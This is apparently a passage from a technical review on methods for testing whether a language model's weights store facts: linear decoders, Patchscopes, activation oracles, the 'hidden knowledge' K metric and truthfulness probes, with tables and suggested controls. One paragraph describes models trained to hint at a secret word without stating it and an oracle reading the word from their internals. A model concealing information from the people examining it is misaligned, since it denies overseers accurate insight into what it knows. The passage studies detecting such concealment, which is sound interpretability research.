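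Two of the relations in OLMo-3-7B, presidents' birth years and election years, at first had a faithfulness of 100%. This was because the tokenizer had split off the space before each year, so both the model and the decoder were predicting the space rather than the year. When Rohweder and colleagues moved the space into the prompt, the scores fell to 74% and 79%.

A decoder's output can also describe the wrong subject. For the actor Barry Sobel, the entity lens produced "Jewish", "Israel" and "Holocaust", which fit the Brazilian rabbi Henry Sobel. For the star rho01 Cnc, it produced "machining" and "manufacturing", because CNC also stands for computerized numerical control. If the model's vector represents another entity with a similar name, the decoder's output is not evidence of whether the weights store a fact about the intended one.

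Linear relations carry a particular risk of false positives. Lu and colleagues invented 200 subjects for each of 15 relations and asked four models about them. The models should have declined to answer, but the better a linear map fitted a relation on real subjects, the more often they made up an answer, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.84. For example, models placed the invented Tedoso Hall in the United States and the invented star Bolo-03459 in Scorpius. Lu and colleagues suspect that a linear relation makes it easy for a model to get from any name to a plausible object, though they note that their evidence is only correlational.

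A decoder always outputs an answer, so it will give a country even for the invented Tedoso Hall. Lu and colleagues didn't apply their linear maps to the invented subjects, but a tester could do so for comparison, just as the test of Adriaan Pauw's birthplace uses other Dutchmen. If the decoder gives "United States" for many of the invented landmarks, the same answer for a real one is weak evidence that the weights store its location.

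## Moving the subject's representation into another prompt

A linear decoder replaces the model's later layers with a single matrix, which is too simple for many relations. A tester can instead keep the later layers and run them on a new prompt. *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) saves a vector from one run of a model and patches it into a second run, whose prompt leads the model to state the vector's content in words. The method needs no training examples, and the answer can be any text.

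### One patch, step by step

Suppose a tester wants to get the capital of France out of the subject representation of "France".

1. Run the model on a source prompt that mentions the subject, such as "She spent the summer in France".
2. Save the vector at the last token of the subject's name after some layer, called the source layer.
3. Write a target prompt that asks for the attribute but has a placeholder instead of the subject, such as "The capital of X is".
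4. Run the model on the target prompt up to a chosen target layer, and replace the vector at "X" with the saved one.
5. Let the run continue from there and generate text. If "Paris" appears, the patch has extracted the object.

The second run has no access to the source prompt except through the saved vector. Ghandeharioun and colleagues describe each version of the method by five choices:

- the target prompt
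- the position in it that receives the vector
- a mapping applied to the vector on the way, which usually leaves it unchanged
- the target model, which may be the original model or another one
- the target layer

Several older tools are special cases. For example, the attribute lens uses a relation's linear decoder as the mapping and the last layer as the target.

### Only facts the model already states

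To test the method on facts, Ghandeharioun and colleagues used GPT-J and the relations that Hernandez and colleagues had collected for their linear decoders. For each subject, they took five Wikipedia passages as source prompts. The target prompt stated the relation and ended with the placeholder, as in "The largest city in x". They tried every combination of source and target layer. For each source layer, they counted a patch as correct if the object appeared in the first 20 generated tokens for at least one target layer, then averaged over source layers.

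The patch did significantly better than a linear probe trained on the subject representations on six of the 12 relations with enough data, about as well on five, and worse on one, the category an object belongs to. Seven of the relations were factual and five were common sense, with 1,453 examples in all. The table gives the factual relations.

| Relation | Probe | Patch |
|---|---|---|
| Company's CEO | 5.0% | 47.8% |
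| Country's currency | 17.7% | 51.0% |
| Food's country of origin | 5.1% | 63.8% |
| Athlete's position | 75.9% | 72.2% |
| Athlete's sport | 53.8% | 46.3% |
| Product's maker | 58.9% | 63.2% |
| Star's constellation | 17.5% | 18.4% |

The comparison favours the patch in two ways. Nearly every company has a different CEO, so the probe's training labels seldom include the right answer for a test company. The probe also makes only one prediction per vector, while the patch is tried at each of GPT-J's 28 target layers. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of being right by luck, at least one would be right 76% of the time. Attempts at neighbouring layers tend to agree, so the true figure is lower, but the experiment has no baseline to show how much.

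Even so, the CEO result suggests that some linear decoders fail because they are linear. In the same model, Hernandez and colleagues' linear decoders rarely named the right CEO. They did little better on people's fathers, where the patch got 25%.

However, Ghandeharioun and colleagues kept only facts that GPT-J already stated in response to an ordinary prompt. Like the test of the attribute lens on baited prompts, their experiment therefore doesn't show whether the method works when the model answers wrongly. The method missed about half of the CEO facts they kept, so a failed patch is weak evidence that the model doesn't store a fact. To measure how often the method finds facts the model fails to state, a tester would have to run it on the excluded examples and compare the results with a baseline for guessing.

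### When the same model does the decoding

If the second run uses the same model as the first, a right answer can come only from that model's weights, the target prompt or luck. Once the tester has ruled out the prompt and luck, a right answer shows that the model stores the fact, but not that the moved vector holds it.

The vector for "France" might only identify the country, and the layers after the patch might then look up the capital, as they would if the tester had typed "France" instead of "X". Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge that computation after the patch can add information, so the method doesn't guarantee that the vector itself stores everything in the output.

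The target layer affects how much information the model can add to the patched vector. In GPT-J, a vector patched in after layer 3 passes through 25 more layers, while one patched in after layer 25 passes through only three. Success at a late layer is therefore better evidence that the vector itself contained the fact. Ghandeharioun and colleagues had the most success when both the source and target layers were early or in the middle, and less when the target layer was late. This could be because later layers do much of the lookup, but Ghandeharioun and colleagues offer another explanation, that the placeholder interferes more when the patch comes late.

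A test of storage alone doesn't need to determine whether the vector or the later layers supply the fact. But if the vector only identifies the subject, patching it in amounts to rewording the question, and can recover a fact only if the new wording helps. Patching may do more than rewording when the model fails because of the order in which its layers work.

In one experiment, Ghandeharioun and colleagues tested Vicuna 13B, a chat model, on two-step questions such as "Who is the current CEO of the company that created Visual Basic Script?" They selected 46 questions for which the model could state both facts separately. It answered 19.6% of the combined questions correctly, and 35.7% when told to think step by step. They then moved the vector at the end of "the company that created Visual Basic Script" into an earlier layer of a run on "The current CEO of", so the model could use it to look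 up the CEO. With this method, the model answered 50% of the questions correctly.

The patch probably fixed some failures to combine facts, but the 50% overstates how many. A question counted as answered if any pair of source and target layers produced the right name, so this 40-layer model got up to 1,600 attempts at each question. The tester also has to know where to split the question. And since the model could already state both facts, the experiment shows that patching can repair a failure to use stored facts, but not that it can find facts the model never states.

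### When another model does the decoding

Ghandeharioun and colleagues suggest that a more capable model could help explain the vectors of a smaller one. To test this, they took vectors for 200 popular and 200 obscure subjects from Vicuna 7B, converted them with a learned matrix, and patched them into Vicuna 13B. The target prompt asked for a short description of the subject. For both popular and obscure subjects, the larger model's descriptions were generally closer to Wikipedia's than the smaller model's descriptions of its own vectors.

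That could mean the larger model is better at putting the smaller one's knowledge into words, or that it recognises the subject from the vector and describes it from its own knowledge. The score doesn't distinguish between these explanations, because it measures agreement with Wikipedia, not with what the smaller model has stored.

In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) examined this problem using Patchscopes and Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT). LIT, by Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, trains a copy of a model to answer questions about vectors from a whole passage. In the first experiment, the same model produced and decoded the vectors. The baseline gave the model the original text and the question, with no vectors. The table shows average accuracy over six relations from Hernandez and colleagues' collection.

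| Model | Patch | LIT | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38% | 64% | 64% |
| Ministral 8B | 27% | 61% | 68% |

Neither method beat the text alone, so neither gave evidence that the vectors held more than the input. Li and colleagues also trained a model to reconstruct the input text from the vectors after layer 15. Given the vectors for every token, it reconstructed the text almost perfectly. Llama answered 64% of the questions correctly from the reconstructed text, compared with 61% for LIT on vectors from the same layer. A trained decoder could therefore do well by recovering the text and answering from its own knowledge, a shortcut known as text inversion.

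A single vector held much less of the text. The reconstruction from one vector changed "after moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" to "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005". A decoder given a single vector may therefore describe the right kind of thing but the wrong subject.

### Facts that only one of the models has

To test whether the decoded facts come from the model that supplies the representation or from the model that decodes it, Li and colleagues invented people, each with a country and a favourite food, drink, music genre, sport and board game. They trained one model on biographies and interviews of these people and used another model without that training as the decoder. The source prompt gave only a name, as in "My name is Mohammad Aziz".

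In one version, the attributes were shuffled, so that Aziz might come from France instead of Pakistan. LIT then read the vectors of a Llama model trained on the shuffled facts. For 3% of the people, it gave the country the model had learned, and for 94% it gave the country from the unshuffled version, which fits the name. A tester who didn't know about the shuffling would have thought the Llama model held beliefs that came from the decoder.

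Another version used invented names and invented attributes, such as a sport called Zephyrball. The model trained on these facts stated 50% to 92% of them, depending on the attribute, but both decoding methods scored zero on all six attributes. The test missed the stored facts because the decoder didn't know the answers and couldn't read them from the vectors.

Li and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 200 invented people and at most ten possible values for each attribute. They trained the first model on all 200 people and the decoder on 160 of them. On the 40 people new to the decoder, the patch averaged 35% and LIT 24%. They then kept the trained decoder but gave it vectors from an ordinary Llama model that had none of this training. These vectors could not contain the facts, so a faithful decoder should have scored zero, but the patch averaged 37% and LIT 27%.

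Li and colleagues conclude that the decoder draws on its own knowledge. Some of the score may also come from guessing, since a random pick from ten values is right a tenth of the time and the test tries the patch at each of 32 layers. Either way, the decoders did no worse when the vectors came from a model without the facts, so a right answer was not evidence that the first model stored them.

The decoder can also fail for reasons unrelated to storage. When Li and colleagues trained Ministral to read Llama's vectors, it averaged 8% accuracy on the six real relations, compared with 64% when Llama read its own. For a sentence about paella and the Balearic Islands, Ministral named Japan as the country of origin. They acknowledge that better training might have helped.

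### Models trained on many kinds of question

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) respond to this critique with a decoder trained on about a million varied examples. The decoder, called an activation oracle, is a copy of the original model trained further to take vectors as part of its prompt and answer questions about them in ordinary language. Its training tasks are answering questions about instructions given to the model, answering yes-or-no questions about texts, and predicting the words before or after a vector's position.

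Another version of the shuffled test used 100 fictional people. The oracle's training included no vectors from the model that had learned these people's attributes, so the oracle could not have learned the facts itself. For the open models, accuracy rose from about 5% without the special training to about 14% with all of it. Most values belonged to only three to five of the 100 people, so always giving the same answer would score about 3 to 5%. The shuffling also rules out inference from the names, so some of the facts must have been in the vectors.

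This is stronger evidence about the vector than the original model's own decoding, because the oracle's weights couldn't supply the answer. The models being tested answered over 80% of open-ended questions about the same people, but the oracle missed roughly five out of six of the facts they could state. The same models did little better than chance on yes-or-no versions of those questions, which Karvonen and colleagues take as a sign that the vectors may not hold the facts robustly. For Claude Haiku 3.5, the oracle reached 35%, but training on more kinds of task made no clear difference.

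They also tried the oracle on 20 models that other researchers had trained to give hints about a secret word without stating it. This test is closer to the problem of unstated facts, although these models were trained to withhold the word rather than failing to recall it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that uses the model's internals.

Testers rarely know which real facts the decoder lacks. They could use facts that became public after the decoder's training cutoff but before the other model's. They would also need to check what the oracle learned in its special training. Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracle partly on questions about whether statements from Hernandez and colleagues' relations are true, so those relations would be a poor test of it.

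### Oracles that guess

An oracle usually gives an answer even when it has little to go on. Karvonen and colleagues report that theirs often guesses wrong because they didn't train it to express uncertainty. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) finds that the confidence an oracle writes when asked gives almost no information about whether its answer is correct.

In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce both guessing and vagueness by replacing part of the training data with questions about what a model would write next in its reasoning, chosen to be hard to answer from the text so far. This made the answers more specific, but the oracles still often invented details, and text inversion still made them hard to evaluate.

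Drawing several answers and keeping only those that agree works better. On the secret words, a single answer was right 46.6% of the time. When Bauer and colleagues drew ten answers and required at least eight to agree, 94.3% of the remaining answers were right, but the filter kept only 19.4% of the questions. That is about 18 of the roughly 47 right answers per 100 questions. Requiring agreement also doesn't remove a guess that the oracle makes every time, such as Pakistan for anyone called Mohammad Aziz.

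The vector may still hold a fact that the oracle doesn't report. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes what a vector represents from what an oracle can put into words, and describes oracles that become unable to read particular concepts after further training.

### Errors in the patch itself

Even when the same model does the decoding, the placeholder is one source of error. The patch replaces the vector at "X" only from the target layer onwards, and tokens generated later can still attend to the original "X" in the layers below. When Ghandeharioun and colleagues patched in the vector for Paris Hilton, Vicuna 13B correctly described her at layer 6, but from layer 7 onwards it wrote about placeholders and variables. To see what the prompt produces without a subject, a tester can patch in a neutral vector, such as the average over many subjects, and check whether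 the same answer appears.

The choice of layers can make the test miss a stored fact or count a lucky guess as one. In Vicuna 13B, the vector at the end of "Diana, Princess of Wales" produced a description of Wales after layers 1 to 3, a general description of the title after layers 4 and 5, and a description of Diana only after layer 6. With a patch from layer 2, the model would therefore answer a question about Wales instead of Diana. Trying every layer solves this problem but gives the model more chances to guess correctly.

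Li and colleagues measured this by asking a Llama model the same question in plain text 32 times and counting it as correct if any answer was right. On the shuffled facts, the model got 19% of both favourite sports and board games right, compared with 24% and 27% for the patch. The text-only model had no information about these people, so most of the patch's apparent success was probably luck. The tester should choose the layers on other subjects beforehand, or give every control the same number of attempts. Results can also vary between runs. When Li and colleagues changed only how they scheduled the computation, the patch's average accuracy on the six real relations went from 38% to 49%.

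The target prompt can also lead the model to guess. "The official currency of x" calls for a currency whatever the vector contains. Given a vector from a sentence about a New Zealand fifty-cent coin, Llama continued with the dirham of the United Arab Emirates. Prompts that suggest a particular answer are worse. When Li and colleagues wrote that the currency must be the shekel, LIT's output agreed. To measure guessing, the tester can patch in vectors from similar subjects, just as similar subjects can be swapped into reworded questions.

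The last error comes from putting a vector where the model would never produce it. Its length may be wrong for the target layer, or the later layers may respond to it in ways that play no part in normal recall. Karvonen and colleagues found that replacing vectors outright during training made the vectors at the placeholder positions grow up to 100,000 times longer. They now add the saved vector to the existing one after matching their lengths:

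h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

Here h is the vector at the placeholder, v is the saved vector, and ‖ ‖ is a vector's length. This keeps the scale right but leaves the placeholder's own vector in the sum.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) shows that an unnatural patch can be misleading. It takes pairs of facts that a model recalls correctly, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, and searches for a single direction in an MLP's internal vector that switches one answer to the other. Patching along that direction often switched the answer, but patching the whole vector had almost no effect. The success depended on a part of the direction that the MLP's output step ignores, so the patch probably changed the answer by a route the model doesn't normally use. Patchscopes moves whole vectors, so this exact problem doesn't arise, but a changed answer still doesn't show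 that the model normally uses the vector that way.

As a control, the tester can type the subject's name into the target prompt instead of patching, so the model computes the vector at that position itself. If the typed name gives the same answer, the patch isn't needed to explain it. If only the patch gives the right answer, the tester should check that the same source and target layers also work for subjects the model answers correctly.

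Suppose a model names the wrong instrument for the bassist Bobby Paterson. The tester fixes the two layers using other musicians, draws 100 answers for each vector, and gets these invented results:

| What stands at "X" in the target prompt | Answers that name the bass |
|---|---|
| Paterson's vector | 70% |
| Average vector of many musicians | 10% |
| Vectors of 50 Scottish musicians of his time who play other instruments | 15% |
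| "Bobby Paterson", typed as text | 10% |

If the same model did the decoding, its weights probably link Paterson to the bass, and the patch has brought out a fact that the typed question didn't. If the third row were 60%, the model would be answering "bass" for Scottish musicians in general, and Paterson's 70% would be weak evidence that it links him to the instrument. If the fourth row were 70%, the model could state the fact under this wording, and the tester would have found that out without a patch.

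## Ranking the right answer above wrong ones

In most of the tests so far, the model, or a tool that reads its vectors, has to produce the answer. A tester can instead supply a list of candidate answers and check how the model rates each one. If the right answer scores higher than all the wrong ones, the weights may store the fact even if the model never states it. Gekhman and colleagues based their definition of knowledge on this idea.

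### Counting pairs

Take the fact (France, capital, Paris). The tester collects every way of naming the object ("Paris", "the city of Paris") and every way of naming other things of the same type ("London", "NYC"), then pairs each right answer with each wrong one. A scoring method takes a question and a candidate answer and uses the model to produce a number, which should be higher for right answers. For one wording q of the question,

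K(q) = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher) ÷ (all pairs)

K is the average of K(q) over all wordings. K* is 1 if K is exactly 1 and 0 otherwise, so it is 1 only for facts where the method orders every pair correctly. A method that scores answers at random gets a K of about 0.5.

K always depends on the scoring method. External methods use only the probabilities that the model gives to tokens, while internal methods can also use its vectors. A model has *hidden knowledge* of a set of facts if

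average K under an internal method > average K under the best external method + Δ

where Δ is a margin that rules out chance differences. The definition applies to a whole set of facts and doesn't say which of them are hidden.

Gekhman and colleagues compared one internal method, the probe, with three external ones:

- Answer probability is the probability that the model writes the candidate when asked the question.
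- Normalised probability is the nth root of that number for an answer of n tokens, so that long answers don't lose just because they are long.
- P(True) is the probability that the model calls the candidate correct when shown it.
- The probe is a linear classifier that reads the model's vector after it has processed the question and the candidate, and estimates how likely the candidate is to be right.

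Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) introduced P(True) in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They showed a model a question and a proposed answer, asked whether the answer was (A) True or (B) False, and recorded the probability of "A". In a 52-billion-parameter model, answers with a P(True) above 50% were far more likely to be right than its answers in general. But models had difficulty judging their own answers, and without example judgements in the prompt, P(True) was close to 50% for a typical answer. Models of every size were better at judging answers from smaller models, perhaps because a model's own errors are the ones it rates most plausible.

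### The Volvo B58

One question in the study was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. The table shows how Gemma 2 9B scored six candidate answers, of which the first two are right.

| Candidate | Answer probability | Normalised probability | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (right) | about 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
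| Volvo (right) | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | about 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | about 0 | 0.041 | about 0 | 0.002 |

Two right and four wrong answers make eight right-wrong pairs. By answer probability, "Volvo" ranks above every wrong candidate except "BMW", and "Volvo Buses" ranks above none, so K = 3/8 = 0.375. Normalising moves "BMW Group" above "Volvo", which leaves two pairs in the right order and K = 2/8 = 0.25. By P(True), "Volvo Buses" ranks above three wrong candidates and ties with "BMW Group", which doesn't count, and "Volvo" ranks above two, so K = 5/8 = 0.625. The probe ranks both right answers above all four wrong ones, so K = 8/8 = 1 and K* = 1.

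P(True) does much better than answer probability here, although both are external methods. The model would almost never write "Volvo Buses", but when shown that answer, it gives a 98% probability that it is correct. Across the whole study, P(True) beat the other two external methods for every model and relation. Davidson and colleagues found the same gap between producing an answer and recognizing it with invented facts.

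K measures only how the candidates rank, not how high they score. The probe gives all six candidates less than 50%, so it would label them all false if it had to judge each one. Its K of 1 depends on "Volvo" scoring above "BMW Group", 0.080 to 0.065. The much simpler rule of preferring candidates that share a word with the question would also get a K of 1 here. Gekhman and colleagues removed questions that contain the recorded answer, but this one stayed because it contains only half of "Volvo Buses".

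### What the study found

Gekhman and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, in versions trained to follow instructions, on about 1,700 questions each.

1. They asked each question once with greedy decoding and drew 1,000 more answers by sampling. If the dataset's recorded answer was not among them, they added it. This happened for 64% of questions.
2. A larger model from another family, Qwen2.5 14B, compared each answer with the recorded one and labelled it right or wrong.
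3. They trained the probe on 2,000 other questions, none of which appeared in the test. For each, the right example was the model's own greedy answer, and the wrong example was a sample drawn at a high temperature, which makes unlikely answers more common.
4. They scored every candidate with all four methods and computed K and K*.

Step 3 trains the probe only on questions that the model can answer. If the probe had been trained on everything the model said, labelled right or wrong, most right answers would have come from questions the model knew and most wrong ones from questions it didn't. The probe could then have learned to tell familiar questions from unfamiliar ones, which wouldn't help it choose between two answers to the same question.

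The probe had a higher K than the best external method for all three models and all four relations, by 40% on average. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. These gaps are relative, so if the best external method had a K of 0.5, a 40% gap would put the probe at 0.7. It doesn't mean that 40% of the facts are hidden. Since K cannot exceed 1, a 57% gap implies that Gemma's best external method typically had a K below about 0.64, which is not much better than ordering the answers at random.

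All 1,000 sampled answers were wrong for 56% of the questions. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the recorded answer first even though the model never produced it. Gekhman and colleagues also give a stricter figure of 7.2%, which includes only questions where K* is 1, no sample was right in any wording, and the model gives the recorded answer a probability below 1%.

The difference between the two figures probably comes from questions like the one about the B58, which fails the stricter test because the model never wrote "Volvo Buses" but did write "Volvo". The probability condition can hardly explain the difference, because an answer missing from 1,000 samples almost always has a probability below 1%. The 7.2% amounts to about 125 questions per model, or one in eight of those for which the model never gave a right answer. The study provides no evidence either way for the other seven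 in eight.

The count also depends on how accurate the judge is. The researchers checked 540 of the judge's rejections and found no mistakes, but it rejected more than 200 answers per question about spouses. Even if only one rejection in 2,000 were wrong, about one spouse question in ten would be counted as having no right answer among its samples when it did have one.

K rises with every wrong answer that a right answer outranks, so it doesn't show how often a method ranks a right answer first. The table below gives the percentage of questions answered correctly if the tester takes the top-ranked candidate.

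| How the answer is chosen | Llama | Mistral | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 22.1 | 18.8 | 22.7 |
| Highest answer probability among the samples | 23.6 | 20.0 | 23.2 |
| Highest probe score among the samples | 25.4 | 22.0 | 23.7 |
| Highest probe score, with the recorded answer added | 34.5 | 33.9 | 27.6 |
| Always right if any sample is right | 44.2 | 38.9 | 49.8 |

Gemma has the largest gap in K but gains least from the probe, one point over greedy decoding and another four when the recorded answer is on the list. Llama has the smallest gap but gains three points and then nine. A large gap in K can therefore mean that the probe is better at keeping right answers off the bottom of the list, even if it doesn't often put them at the top. The last row shows that, on average, a right answer was among the samples for 44% of questions, but the probe picked it for only 24%. Gekhman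 and colleagues suggest that many of the right samples were guesses, in which case there was no stored knowledge for the probe to detect.

### Better ways of asking

The definition of hidden knowledge requires at least one internal method that outperforms every external one. Omitting an internal method can therefore only make the study underestimate hidden knowledge, but omitting an external method can make it report hidden knowledge that doesn't exist. The study tried only three external methods and one wording of each question, because sampling and grading so many answers took a lot of compute.

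There is reason to think a better external method exists. Gemma doesn't accept a separate system prompt, so for P(True) the researchers joined the two parts of their prompt into one. Doing the same with the question-answering prompt hadn't worked well enough, so they had written Gemma a new one. An unsuitable prompt could explain part of Gemma's low external score. Kadavath and colleagues found that P(True) improved significantly on questions with short answers when the model first saw five of its own sampled answers. The study didn't include this version, which is also external.

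The probe also had the advantage of training on 4,000 labelled answers, while the external methods used none. A tester could train a small classifier on the same labels, using only the three external scores as input. If this closed much of the gap, much of the probe's lead would have come from the labels and not from the model's vectors.

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, argue that most of what researchers call hidden knowledge is already present in the output probabilities. They gave models a set of premises and a conclusion and asked whether the conclusion followed. Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, said YES to all 1,200 conclusions, half of which were invalid. The researchers then measured AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen valid conclusion scores higher than a randomly chosen invalid one. A probe on the model's vectors reached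 0.964, while the model's preference for YES over NO, computed from its output, reached 0.887. This preference tended to be stronger for valid conclusions, but the model always answered YES because the preference was always positive. Using one higher cut-off for all conclusions raised accuracy from 50% to 81%.

In the largest model that Villuri and colleagues tested, with 8 billion parameters, the probe's lead over the output had shrunk, to a score of 0.989 against 0.980. This gap is far smaller than the 14 to 57% in the study of facts, but the two results don't conflict. A bad cut-off can't explain a low K, because K compares answers to the same question and moving the cut-off doesn't change their order. P(True) is also already the kind of score that Villuri and colleagues recommend as a baseline. Their tasks put everything the model needed in the prompt, and they acknowledge that they haven't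 tested natural tasks. Retrieving a fact from the weights may leave more information in the vectors that doesn't reach the output.

Their results do show how fragile such an output score can be. When they replaced YES and NO with letters, using "B" for a valid conclusion and "A" for an invalid one, the 4-billion-parameter model's AUC fell to 0.03 under one order of the options. The model could tell the conclusions apart almost perfectly but attached the wrong letters to them. The P(True) prompt in the study of facts also used letters, with "A" for correct. Before claiming that knowledge is hidden, researchers should try YES and NO instead of letters, both orders of the options and a few worked examples.

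Calderon and colleagues raise a similar objection about wording. They suggest that knowledge which seems accessible only from a model's internals may be an ordinary encoded fact that the model recalls in some contexts but not others, so the right prompt would bring it out. If so, the fact would not be "hidden", but the weights would still hold it. A test of storage can therefore be valid even if an external method could also reveal the fact, provided that the probe's success came from the model's weights.

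### Does the recorded answer look different?

The 9% and 7.2% both depend on right answers that the researchers added by hand from a dataset, while almost all the competing wrong answers came from the model. If the dataset's answers have a recognisable form, such as a full official name with nothing after it, the probe could rank them first without any information about the fact.

The probe could have learned to treat tidy names as right and strange ones as wrong because of how the researchers chose its training examples. They kept only questions for which the model's greedy answer matched the recorded answer exactly, so every right example had the dataset's wording. The wrong examples came from high-temperature sampling, which tends to produce odd answers.

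Form cannot be the whole explanation. Many wrong candidates, like "BMW", are as tidy as any dataset entry, and the probe has to rank the recorded answer above those too. The probe also usually failed to put the recorded answer first. That answer was missing from the samples for 64% of questions, and the probe put it first in about one in seven of those, or 9% of all questions. But form could still decide the ranking where the probe has only a weak preference.

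No published study seems to have tested this objection for facts. The closest evidence comes from Villuri and colleagues, who also had models write conclusions instead of judging them. They trained one classifier on the model's vectors and another on ten visible features of the written answer, such as its length and format. For a 4-billion-parameter model, the visible features predicted correctness better, with an AUC of 0.947 against 0.818 under strict grading. These models usually failed by writing fragments, which are easy to recognize as wrong. The result may not carry over to facts such as the name of a spouse or record label, where a wrong answer is harder to spot.

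Two of their controls would also work for facts. In one, they hid the premises and showed the model only the conclusion. The probe reached an AUC of 0.817, compared with 0.962 when the model had the premises, which means much of its success had nothing to do with whether the conclusion followed. For facts, the equivalent is to show the model the candidate answer without the question. In the other control, they asked where an ant ends up after a series of moves, and every wrong answer was the right answer to another puzzle. Right and wrong answers therefore had the same form, and a probe given only the answer scored exactly 0.500.

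A tester could do the same with recorded answers. If the model never names the right author of a certain novel, the tester adds the recorded author of a different novel from the same country and decade to the candidates. The tester then counts how often, across all such questions, the probe ranks the wrong name first. If that happened for 8% of questions, ranking the right author first for 9% would be almost no evidence that the model stores the answers. If it happened for 1%, the form and general plausibility of the right answers would explain little of the 9%.

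### Right by elimination

A model can also rank the right answer first because the wrong ones are easy to reject. If it can rule out two of the four options in a multiple-choice question and guesses between the others, it will be right half the time without storing the answer. The options can also let it work backwards from a fact it stores in the other direction, as with the reversed questions about Bobby Paterson.

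Kadavath and colleagues tried to measure how much models rely on comparing the options. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions on many subjects, they replaced the last option with "none of the above". A model then has to decide whether each remaining option is right, not just which is best. Accuracy dropped sharply, and giving the models 20 example questions didn't restore it. We would expect this if the models had been choosing the least bad option. But they also seemed to be biased against "none of the above" whatever the question, which may explain some of the drop.

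A multiple-choice test with a probe has the same weakness. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) trains two probes on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, one to predict the right option and one to predict the option the model will choose. The second is more accurate, often above 90%, and the two disagree often enough for the paper to conclude that the models encode knowledge they fail to use. The paper counts the model as having the knowledge whenever the first probe picks the right option. With four options, a probe would pick the right one a quarter of the time by guessing at random, and half the time if it could eliminate two wrong options and guessed between the rest. The method can therefore support a claim about the average over many questions, if it comes with the right baseline, but not about any single question.

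K is more demanding because the wrong answers are sampled from the model itself, so they are ones it is relatively likely to give. K still depends on which wrong answers are in the list. In the B58 example, "BMW engines" is not a company and Stellantis is a poor guess, and these two account for four of the five pairs that P(True) ranks correctly. Without them, P(True)'s K falls from 0.625 to 0.25, while the probe's stays at 1. K* is safer than K because a single strong wrong answer brings it to 0, but this also makes it more sensitive to labelling mistakes.

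### Truth or familiarity

Even a probe that ranks answers well may be picking up something other than truth. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, trained linear probes to detect whether a model's answer was right. The models answered at length, and the signal was strongest at the tokens of the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. On TriviaQA, the probe reached an AUC of 0.85 for Mistral-7B, compared with 0.75 for the best score based on output probabilities. For Llama 3 8B, the figures were 0.83 and 0.79.

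Much of this signal is about the question. A probe on the last token of the question already had an AUC of 0.76. Mistral had not yet written an answer, so the probe must have been estimating how likely the model was to get such a question right. An estimate like this separates easy questions from hard ones, but it can't distinguish two answers to the same question. Orgad and colleagues also found that probes trained on one task seldom outperformed the output probabilities on another, except when the tasks called for similar skills, such as recalling facts. They conclude that models have no single internal marker of truth.

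Their last experiment tests whether the probe does more than recognise easy questions. They sampled 30 answers to each question and used the probe to choose one. Accuracy rose overall, and it rose by 30 to 40 points on questions that the model usually got wrong but sometimes got right, and on questions where a right and a wrong answer were about equally common. The size of these gains is partly due to how they sorted the questions. If one wrong answer makes up at least half of the samples, choosing the most frequent answer will always fail, so any method that sometimes picks another answer will look better. But a probe that only recognised easy questions could not have improved accuracy at all.

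Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, argue that internal states mostly reflect whether a model is drawing on stored associations rather than whether its answer is true. In their example, Barack Obama's name often appears near "Chicago" in training text. A model may use that association to answer correctly when Chicago is the right answer, or to say wrongly that he was born there, and its internal states may look the same in both cases.

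They tested this on 12,293 factual prompts and sorted the wrong answers into two kinds.

1. They ran the prompt normally and recorded the model's probabilities for the next token.
2. They ran it again but blocked attention to the subject's tokens, and measured how much the probabilities changed.
3. If the change was larger than the average for right answers, they called the error *associated*, because it depended heavily on the subject. Otherwise they called it *unassociated*.

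They then trained detectors to tell right answers from each kind of error. The table shows the AUC for Llama-3-8B.

| What the detector uses | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Vector at the subject's last token | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Vector at the last token of the prompt | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Answer probability | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 |

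The detectors work on errors the model makes without using the subject, but they are weak on errors that come from a real association. Page views detect the unassociated errors almost as well as the vectors do, which suggests that the probes there are largely detecting how familiar the subject is. Training the models to decline questions they would get wrong showed the same pattern. After training, Llama refused 82% of new questions of the unassociated kind but only 33% of the associated kind.

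This is a strong argument against treating a truthfulness probe as a lie detector, but a weaker one against a test of storage. The associated errors are by definition the hardest cases, since they depend on the subject more than the average right answer does. They made up 16% of all Llama's errors and about 29% of its errors on the most viewed subjects. The vectors also scored better than chance on them, at 0.65 to 0.69, while answer probability and page views did not.

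K compares answers to the same question, whereas Cheang and colleagues compared answers to different questions. If a probe scored candidates only by how strongly they are associated with Obama, it would rank Chicago above Honolulu as his birthplace, and K* would be 0. Chicago would probably be among the candidates, because the wrong ones come from the model's own samples. Gekhman and colleagues similarly argue that a model may represent an answer as doubtful without storing the right one, and that ranking all the candidates for one question is much better evidence that the model stores the fact.

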